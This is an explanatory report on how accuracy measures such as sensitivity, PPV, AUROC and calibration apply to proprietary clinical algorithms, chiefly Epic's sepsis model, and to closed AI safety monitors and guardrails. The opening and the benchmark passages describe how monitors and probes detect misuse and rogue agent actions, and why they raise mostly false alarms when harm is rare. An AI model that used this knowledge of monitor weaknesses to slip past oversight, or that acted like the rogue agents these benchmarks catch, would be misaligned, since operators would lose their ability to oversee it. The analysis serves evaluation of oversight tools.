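# What independent validation of vendor clinical algorithms predicts for proprietary AI safety monitors

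## How the accuracy of a detection tool is measured

A detection tool is a program that reads records and flags those likely to contain what its user is looking for, such as signs that a patient is about to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or a chatbot user's request for help with a cyberattack. Companies sell many of these tools as closed products, giving customers the output and some documentation but keeping the model and its training data private. Hospitals have used closed tools for years, and independent researchers have tested several of them. Companies that deploy AI systems now buy closed tools to monitor them. Sellers in both markets describe accuracy with the same few measures, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

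### Clinical algorithms and AI monitors

A clinical algorithm uses data from a patient's electronic record to score the risk of an event such as sepsis, an unplanned transfer to intensive care or a readmission within 30 days. The company that supplies the record system often supplies the algorithm too. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) estimated from the survey answers of 2,203 US hospitals that about two-thirds used predictive AI in 2025. Among those users, 74% had models from their record-system developer, 68% had models from other companies, and 55% had developed some themselves. The largest developer, Epic Systems, holds 41.3% of the inpatient market, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic trains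 its models on data from a small number of hospitals and then offers them to all its customers, either unchanged or adjusted to the customer's own patients.

An AI monitor reads an AI system's inputs, outputs, reasoning or actions and flags those that look harmful. A monitor that can block a request or reply in real time is called a guardrail. Some monitors use a second language model to read the text. Others, called activation monitors or probes, are small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal numerical states as it generates each word. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the company Reflection AI built for its own model.

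*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested guardrails from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google, NVIDIA and IBM. Some, like Meta's, are models anyone can download, while Microsoft and Amazon sell theirs as online services. The customers are firms that offer the public a language model or publish other people's posts. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* for its service, Azure AI Content Safety, lists social networks, online shops, gaming platforms and news sites among the intended users.

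Vendors differ in what they tell customers about accuracy before a sale. Epic puts its vendor figures, meaning performance numbers from the company that makes or sells a tool, in briefs that only institutions with an account can open. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes its figures on the product page for *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. It advertises "up to 99% accuracy" for a feature that identifies correct model responses, and says its content filters help customers "block up to 88% of harmful multi modal content". It gives no false-alarm rate, test set or alarm setting for either number. On its news blog, AWS calls the same 88% "accuracy", although the share of harmful content blocked is not the same as accuracy. Microsoft declines to give a figure, writing that there is "no universally applicable estimate of accuracy", and urges customers to test the service on real data before they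 deploy it. This describes the problem fairly but gives the buyer no claim to check.

These services also return little detail. Azure AI Content Safety gives a severity level of 0, 2, 4 or 6 for each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm). Kang and colleagues left out every measure that needs a continuous score, because neither Microsoft's service nor Amazon's returned one in 2025. Amazon has since added some detail. In June 2026 it released a new guardrail interface for AI agents, announced in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), and AWS's documentation page *Example configurations, results, and scores* shows a confidence score beside each piece of personal information that the service detects.

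### Sensitivity, false alarms, AUROC and calibration

All the measures compare the tool's calls with the correct answers, so testers first need a rule for deciding which cases are actually positive. This rule is called the target definition. For sepsis, it might be a set of laboratory criteria or a doctor's diagnosis; for harmful content, it is usually a written policy. Two testers who use different target definitions can report different accuracy for the same tool on the same records.

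Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in their data, 434 had a malignant tumour, so the prevalence, or share of all cases that are true cases, was 49%. ADNEX produces a probability for each woman, but the surgical team has to decide between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. A threshold, the score above which the tool raises an alarm, converts the probability into a decision. With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour and 164 had a benign one. Of the 316 women it did not flag, 20 had a malignant tumour.

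Three rates follow from those counts:

- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the tool flags: 414 of 434, or 95%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the tool flags: 164 of 460, or 36%. Medical papers usually report one minus this number, the specificity.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of alarms that are true cases: 414 of 578, or 72%.

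Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a tool flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of problem-free cases that it flags. Both are calculated for groups defined by whether a problem exists, which nobody knows when the alarm goes off. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that turn out to be correct, so it is the number that matters to the nurse or reviewer who has to respond.

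Lowering the threshold catches more true cases and sets off more false alarms, so choosing one means weighing missed cases against false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Microsoft leaves the setting to its customers and suggests that they try another severity threshold if they find false alarms or misses. A sensitivity figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a tool that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%.

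The same threshold can give different results in different patient populations. Patel and colleagues give the example of Epic's End-of-Life Care Index, which two research groups tested as a predictor of death within a year, both using a threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, it flagged 63% of those who died and 30% of those who did not. Among people aged 65 or older in the south-eastern United States, it flagged 23% of those who died and 2% of those who did not.

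To compare tools without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that the tool scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91. AUROC measures only how well the tool ranks cases, and Van Calster and colleagues stress that no AUROC value establishes that a model is useful. Gao (2026) makes the same point about AI monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, noting that an operator has to run the monitor at one threshold, with a limited tolerance for false alarms, while AUROC averages over many thresholds the operator would never choose.

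Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives a hundred women a 20% risk of cancer, about twenty of them should have it. In the ADNEX data there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model's probabilities implied, even though it ranked the women well. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the ranking, so the AUROC would stay at 0.91, but no woman would reach the usual threshold for the extensive operation. Most of the hospital studies that Patel and colleagues reviewed did not report calibration. Outsiders cannot calculate calibration for a monitor that returns only a severity level or a yes or no.

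### Why rare harms produce mostly false alarms

PPV depends on the tool and also on how common true cases are:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Its maker tests it on a million transcripts, half of them harmful, and a customer then runs it on a million transcripts, 100 of them harmful.

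| | Test set, half harmful | Live traffic, 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transcripts | 500,000 | 100 |
| Harmless transcripts | 500,000 | 999,900 |
| True alarms | 450,000 | 90 |
| False alarms | 5,000 | 9,999 |
| PPV | about 99% | about 0.9% |

Both columns describe the same monitor. On the live traffic, a reviewer would read about 112 alarms for each real case found. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful transcripts would have a PPV of only 1%. For half the alarms to be correct, the maker would have to cut the false-positive rate from 1% to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless transcripts.

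Some recent benchmarks of AI monitors do this calculation, but with much higher prevalence. *StepShield* (2026), which is built from the records of AI agents, some of which go rogue, uses a rate of 8.1%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether a monitor can predict an unethical action before the AI takes it, assumes 8%. This is the rate of malicious requests from users, used as the closest available stand-in for misbehaviour by the model itself. In *StepShield*, a language model acting as judge had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a PPV of 60%. A simpler pattern-matching monitor caught 86% of rogue cases but also flagged 78% of the harmless ones, so its PPV was 8.9%. If only 100 cases in a million were rogue, the better monitor's PPV would fall to about 0.2%. PPV therefore depends as much on how often deployed systems misbehave as on the quality of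 the monitor, and the rate of misbehaviour is much harder to find out.

A monitor with a low PPV can still be useful. If an alarm only sends the transcript to a slower and more accurate monitor, ten thousand false alarms in a million transcripts may be acceptable. Alfano and colleagues note that developers often pair probes with such a second stage. The same number of false alarms would be much harder to tolerate if each one blocked a paying customer or woke a doctor.

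The buyer also needs to know whether the false-positive rate is per step or per task. An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and the monitor may score each step. Gao calculates that, if errors are independent, a 5% false-positive rate per step gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten harmless steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

### Internal, independent and local validation, and silent trials

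In an internal validation, the maker tests the finished tool on data from the same source as the training data, typically a portion it held back. Reflection AI's test of its probe is a recent example. The company generated much of its data with automated attacks on AI agents, had a language model label each passage under the company's own policy on cyber misuse, and held back some of the transcripts for testing. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of a separate group of harmless transcripts, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Because both monitors were tested on the same material, this is decent evidence that the probe is better at the task Reflection AI set. It is weaker evidence of how well the probe would work on customers' traffic, which may look quite different from automated attacks.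 The harmless transcripts were deliberately difficult, so the false-positive rate on ordinary work could well be lower than 5%.

External validation means testing on data from another place, period or setting. Some studies apply the term to a random split of one hospital's patients, which the review *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* points out is still internal validation. Internal and external results can differ a good deal. Among the models for sepsis after surgery that *Before Sepsis Strikes* reviews, one had an AUROC of 0.892 on its developers' own data and 0.782 on outside data, while another fell only from 0.738 to 0.730.

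A maker can also run an external validation itself and choose the hospital. Independent validation is stricter because people who do not sell the tool test the finished product on data its maker did not choose. Only this kind of test can show whether a vendor's accuracy figure holds outside the vendor's control. Such tests are far from routine, even in medicine. Of the 45 studies in *Before Sepsis Strikes*, only 15 tested their main model in a later period, at another centre or through independent investigators.

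An independent result from one hospital may not hold at another, because patients and measurement procedures vary between places and change over time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* therefore rejects the idea that a model can be validated once and for all. Local validation, which tests a tool on data from the organisation that will use it, partly addresses this problem, but it needs more data than buyers may expect. Microsoft suggests that customers could start with 50 texts or images per category and then repeat the exercise. If a tool raised no false alarms on 50 harmless texts, its false-positive rate could still be nearly 6%, which would mean almost 60,000 false alarms on a million harmless transcripts.

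A silent trial, which hospitals also call shadow mode, runs the tool on live data without showing anyone its alarms. Patel and colleagues recommend it as the minimum before any Epic model goes into clinical use. It shows how many alarms staff would face at the true local prevalence, and it also gives the PPV if someone checks the flagged cases. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because someone has to look for the cases the tool missed. In a hospital, many of those come to light later in the patient's record, but in the million-transcript example, the monitor misses ten harmful transcripts, and a reviewer reading unflagged ones at random would need to read about 99,000 to find one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUROC, PPV and similar measures, but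 far fewer checked the tool's output against what had happened to patients on site, and there were no formal guidelines for these trials. A silent trial also cannot show whether the alarms would help, because nobody acts on them.

Researchers have independently tested several closed clinical algorithms, most prominently the Epic sepsis model, and compared the results with what the vendors reported. Vendors of closed AI monitors give buyers similar figures, and the same arithmetic applies, though these tools watch software and its users instead of patients. What can buyers reasonably expect of those monitors, given the clinical results?

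## Hospital studies of the Epic sepsis model

No closed clinical algorithm has better-documented outside tests than Epic's sepsis model. Epic released version 1 in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Version 1 is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up the items in a patient's record, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Epic set the weights using 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. In Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explains the score as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital picks its own alert threshold, and Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*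 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

Epic put the AUROC of version 1 between 0.76 and 0.83. That range came from the company's internal documents and from results Epic had reported with researchers at other health systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) rated the model as moderately accurate across five hospitals, and more accurate than the warning score they already used. The model did not run in those hospitals' emergency departments or on all of their wards.

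### The first independent validation

In June 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published what they described as the first independent validation of the model. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) reported this as classifying 63% of patients correctly, but AUROC does not measure the share of patients classified correctly.

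The team then looked at the alerts that a threshold of 6 would produce. Michigan Medicine used that threshold itself, and it was inside Epic's suggested range. The model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis, which leaves 843 that it caught. The other counts follow by subtraction:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
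| Not flagged | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Those cases made up 12% of its 6,971 flags (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The false-positive rate was 17%.

Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already started treatment. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 did not, and they were the patients an alert was most likely to have helped. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, or one for every 38 hospitalisations the model flagged. Epic counted these cases in the model's favour. In a statement to Contagion for *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021), the company said that clinicians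 recognise many septic patients unaided and that the model exists to find harder cases such as these.

Whether 183 patients justify the other 6,788 alerts depends on how the alerts affect the staff. MedCity News reports an example from Anand Habib, a San Francisco doctor who co-wrote an editorial on the study. One of his patients had a lung disease that caused breathlessness and a fast heart rate, and Epic's system flagged possible sepsis two or three times a day. Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

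### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

Singh, senior author of the Michigan study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the researchers and Epic defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

Epic had counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The Michigan team required clinical evidence. It counted patients as septic if they either met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or had a sepsis diagnosis code and, within six hours of one another, two signs of body-wide inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction.

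Singh objected to Epic's definition of sepsis for two reasons. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes don't reliably identify who had sepsis. Clinicians also sometimes miss sepsis, so a model trained on the cases they recognised, at the time they recognised them, learns to copy their judgement. Wong also criticised the reliance on billing, telling MedCity News that Epic had essentially trained the model to identify patients who would be billed for sepsis.

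Independent evidence supports the view that Epic's figure was accurate for the definition of sepsis it used. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cull and colleagues, at another hospital, used a definition based on diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. A buyer who read 0.83 as a measure of how well the model finds patients who meet clinical criteria for sepsis would still have been misled.

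Dutta and colleagues also measured how much the definition of sepsis affects the AUROC, though for version 2 of the model. They ran it on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, and scored the same predictions against three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 under the CDC's definition, 0.89 under the one Epic had used for training, and 0.94 under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting. The number of patients with sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition. If definitions mattered about as much for version 1, they could account for roughly half of the 0.13 to 0.20 gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's. Differences in timing can account for more than the remaining gap.

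### Scores from before treatment began

Kamran and colleagues, a second Michigan team, tested how well version 1 performed before doctors had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospitalisations between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. For each hospitalisation, they took the model's highest score up to a cut-off time, and repeated the analysis with three different cut-offs. The alert threshold was again 6.

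| Scores that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. All three rows cover the same model, hospital and patients. The model appears to do better than Epic's own figures when every score is counted, but no better than chance when it has to warn of sepsis before the doctors act.

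One likely reason is that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so patients with an order are much more likely to have sepsis. A model that raises the score after an order will often be right, but the doctor who placed the order learns nothing from it. This is a form of leakage, in which the tool uses information that exists only because someone already suspects the outcome. Jenna Wiens, the senior author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encoded clinicians' suspicion, perhaps unintentionally. The results for single types of order fit this account. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the team counted only scores from before a blood culture, which doctors tend to order when they strongly suspect sepsis, but was still 0.61 when they counted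 scores from before fluids.

Kamran and colleagues offer the role of antibiotics as a hypothesis, but their data also allow another explanation, which is that the model has less data early in a stay. The typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, the team built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a loss of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so more than half of Epic's loss may reflect the difficulty of early prediction, while the remaining 0.06 points to leakage.

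The scoring method may also have understated the model's performance. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while patients without sepsis stayed in hospital for a median of 86 hours. The analysis used only the highest score from each stay, and a longer stay gives the model more chances to produce a high one. This would lower the AUROC and might explain why it was below 0.5. The 2021 study also calculated its AUROC per hospitalisation, so the same effect may have lowered its figure of 0.63.

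### Results at other hospitals

Both of those studies came from one academic medical centre. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues published a study of nine hospitals in a single network, covering more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell from other problems in very sick people. The researchers thought such models might be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases. That would make a poor result at a large referral centre like Michigan Medicine less surprising.

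Michigan Medicine reports that sepsis alerts rose sharply at 24 US hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. The same formula was now being applied to a different mix of patients.

Results were sometimes poor at hospitals with fewer very sick patients too. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Staff saw an alert in 7,183 of these visits. Sepsis followed within six hours, the window for which the score is meant, in 550 of them, so the PPV was 7.6%. The paper gives a sensitivity of 14.7%, but this would fall to 10% if the calculation included the 1,703 patients who had an alert and had sepsis outside the window. Over the whole hospital stay, the sensitivity was 41.5% and the PPV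 was 31.4%, but half of the correct alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Some of that delay may have occurred because the hospitals' alert appeared only when someone opened the patient's record. The paper also gives conflicting counts of patients with an alert in the six hours before sepsis, 550 in one place and 1,126 in another. The exact sensitivity is therefore doubtful, but the late alerts fit what other researchers found. *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study of 2019 and 2020 data that compared version 1 of the model with simple scores doctors can work out by hand. Epic's model was more accurate at its highest thresholds, but it missed more cases and warned later.

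### Epic's replies and the evidence on patient outcomes

Epic responded to the 2021 study by criticising its threshold. It told Fierce Healthcare that a score of 6 was low and would suit a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. Two years later, when the comparison with simple scores found that alerts came late, a spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most customers did, and that a lower one would give earlier warnings. Epic was right about the trade-off both times, but the two replies together suggest that version 1 had no threshold that gave early warnings with few alarms. Neither reply addressed the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold.

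Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company also said the Michigan team had tested a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that should come before deployment. But a committee at Michigan Medicine had chosen the threshold of 6 for real alerts. Dutta and colleagues describe version 1's weights as static, so tuning could change who received alerts and at what score, but not how the model ranked patients.

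Epic had a stronger case against the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems, and that accuracy figures were on a website for customers. A hospital that knew to look could therefore have found out that antibiotics raised the score, but researchers and patients outside customer hospitals could not.

Epic's best evidence is about patients' care and outcomes rather than the model's accuracy. In a trial at one emergency department, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, researchers randomly assigned patients to care with or without alerts from version 1 of the model between August and December 2019. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* gives the final numbers as 285 patients with alerts and 313 without. Epic (2021) publicised the result on its website, saying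 that patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and did better, with no increase in harmful treatment. MetroHealth ended the trial early and turned the alerts on for everyone. Epic's director of nursing told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that the result came from people, process and technology working together, and that the warning system was only the first step.

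This is randomised evidence, so it deserves more weight than the other figures Epic has cited. When the results on predictions made before treatment came out, Epic cited a 44% reduction in the odds of dying from sepsis, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Dutta and colleagues trace a figure of the same size to Cull and colleagues' before-and-after study. They think that study has a high potential for bias, because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate without saving anyone. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also cited a much smaller reduction in mortality, 4% in a sample of 11,500 patients.

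The trial is compatible with the poor accuracy results. It was small and took place at one hospital, where a team was ready to respond to alerts, and a mediocre alert can still speed up care if it makes someone look at a patient who would otherwise have waited. The trial cannot show that version 1 would help at Michigan Medicine, where most of the patients the model correctly flagged received timely antibiotics anyway.

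### Version 2

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the fixed formula with gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, and customers can retrain it on their own past patients. The model now predicts sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international standard. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to hospital records, they count a patient as having sepsis if staff take a culture and give antibiotics, and a score of organ function worsens by at least two points at around the same time.

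Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The team included Wong and Singh from the 2021 study, as well as Yasir Tarabichi, who had led the MetroHealth trial. They give Epic's own AUROC as 0.83 to 0.86 across three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees in February 2025. Dutta and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.84 to 0.88, also across three sites. The difference is small, but without a public document, nobody outside Epic can tell which range is right or whether both are.

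| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that threshold | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| PPV, per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV, per score, sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

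This time the results supported the vendor's figure. Version 2's AUROC was slightly below Epic's range at Michigan, within it at Oregon Health & Science University, and above it at Emory in Atlanta and at MetroHealth. Version 2 also performed better than version 1 at all four sites.

The Epic model's threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alarms or miss far more cases than it expected. When each hospital's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, the false-positive rate was four times as high at Michigan as at MetroHealth.

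The excluded cases affect estimates of what share of all sepsis the model catches. Epic advises customers to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, because the early scores are erratic. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count, since they had no usable score. That is reasonable in a test of prediction, because there was hardly any time to make one. But if these patients count as missed, 60% sensitivity falls to 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory.

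False alarms remained common. Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a score above the threshold was followed by sepsis within four hours only 2% to 4% of the time. Staff would have had to respond to 24 to 69 such scores for each one followed by sepsis in that time, or four to eight when counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce interruptions but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

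Michigan is the only site with comparable alert figures for both versions. In the 2021 study, version 1 caught 33% of sepsis cases there with a false-positive rate of 17%. Version 2 caught 60% at the same false-positive rate, a large gain even allowing for the new definition and the exclusions. But the share of alerts that were correct (PPV) rose only from 12% to 13%, because 4.1% of encounters in the later study involved sepsis, compared with 7% in the earlier one.

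All four health systems had retrained the model on their own patients before turning it on, and Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on how it performs without retraining. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard version silently on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston. The AUROC was 0.86, so at these hospitals, at least, the model matched Epic's figure without retraining. At the threshold of 25 that Epic suggested for a first evaluation, sensitivity was 62% and PPV was 14.5%.

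The 0.86 was based on each patient's highest score, taken from the last eight hours before onset for those with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. When Tuttle and colleagues instead used the same data to test, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alarm reduced the AUROC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct ones. Other teams got much better results for individual scores, such as 0.84 over eight hours at Mass General Brigham, but they used a retrained model and did not average separate results for each hour. The choice of method clearly has a large effect on the AUROC, and buyers can't tell from the AUROC on a product sheet which method the vendor used.

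The mix of patients affects the AUROC just as much. Recent studies of version 2 include people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. These visits made up 68% of encounters in Dutta and colleagues' data, where the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The 2021 Michigan study covered only hospitalised patients, so its AUROC of 0.63 is more comparable to the 0.75 than to the 0.89.

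Version 2 does seem to have reduced the problem of late warnings. Wong and colleagues repeated their analysis using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, and the AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues found little or no drop in AUROC when they used only scores from before antibiotics or blood cultures, though under Sepsis-3 it fell to 0.75 before the first lactate test. However, the new target definition still depends on doctors' judgement. A patient whom nobody tested or treated for infection cannot count as a case under Sepsis-3, so these studies cannot measure how well the model detects sepsis that doctors missed altogether. Live alerts can also bias the result in the model's favour, because an alert may prompt the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a true case. Wong and colleagues raise this possibility, though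 they note that the rate of sepsis did not change at any site when version 2 went live.

### Whether criticism led to the better model

Independent researchers exposed a weak model and Epic later revised it, but the dates do not show whether the research prompted the revision. Epic says it began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The start date comes only from the company, and nobody outside it knows whether customers had complained earlier or whether the project changed course after June 2021. The study could still have influenced version 2, which came out 14 months later and addresses the main published criticisms by dropping billing codes and giving useful scores before treatment.

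Epic gave a different reason for the new definition. Its spokesperson said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when the company developed version 1, and that doctors at leading health organisations had helped it decide that Sepsis-3 was the best choice for version 2. The claim about timing may well be true, but Sepsis-3 came out in 2016, two years before Epic released version 1.

The rise in AUROC from 0.63 in 2021 to between 0.82 and 0.92 in 2026 also overstates how much the model improved. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 1 had not improved, but the newer study used different hospitals, a different sepsis definition and many more short emergency visits. Comparing the two versions within that study is fairer, and version 2 still performed clearly better, with roughly twice the PPV. Because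 Epic changed the method and the target definition together and all four sites then retrained the model, the study cannot show which change was responsible.

The criticism had a limited effect on Epic's customers. In August 2025, more than four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of the model, and 95 were using version 2.

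## Reviews and head-to-head tests of clinical algorithms

The sepsis model may be a poor guide to other closed clinical algorithms, because a product that does badly in hundreds of hospitals attracts more research and news coverage than one that works as advertised. Reviews that collect results for many products give a broader picture, as do head-to-head tests, in which researchers run several products on the same data.

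### Epic's figures and the independent averages

Patel and colleagues carried out the first systematic review of Epic's prediction models. They searched for papers published between January 2018 and August 2025 in which researchers had tested a finished Epic model on outside patients and reported an AUROC. They found 22, covering seven models, 34 sites and more than 2.3 million patients. They averaged the AUROCs for each model that had at least two studies. Epic had given customers its own AUROC for six of the seven models.

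| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Independent average | Lowest and highest result | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | single result | 1 |
| Deterioration (death or transfer to intensive care) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
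| Missed appointments ("no-show") | 0.77 | about 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |

The independent result was within 0.03 of Epic's figure for three of the models and at least 0.11 lower for the other three. No independent average was higher than Epic's figure. The sepsis model was therefore one of several that fell well short of Epic's figures, while other Epic models performed about as well as the company said.

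Epic could defend its sepsis figure by pointing to a different definition of sepsis. That defence would be harder to make for the end-of-life and no-show models, because whether a patient died or missed an appointment is much less open to dispute.

Some of these comparisons rest on data from only a few sites. The result for deaths in intensive care comes from one institution, the Mayo Clinic, so it cannot show how the model performs elsewhere. Epic's own figures came from three sites for most of the models and one for the readmission model.

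The sepsis average is less broadly based than its 11 results suggest, because nine come from one hospital network and two from Michigan Medicine. The Michigan Medicine studies covered overlapping periods, so they probably counted some patients twice. All 11 results concern version 1, so the average does not describe the newer model. The average also depends on which of Kamran and colleagues' three figures is included. Patel and colleagues used the middle one, 0.62.

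### Differences between hospitals

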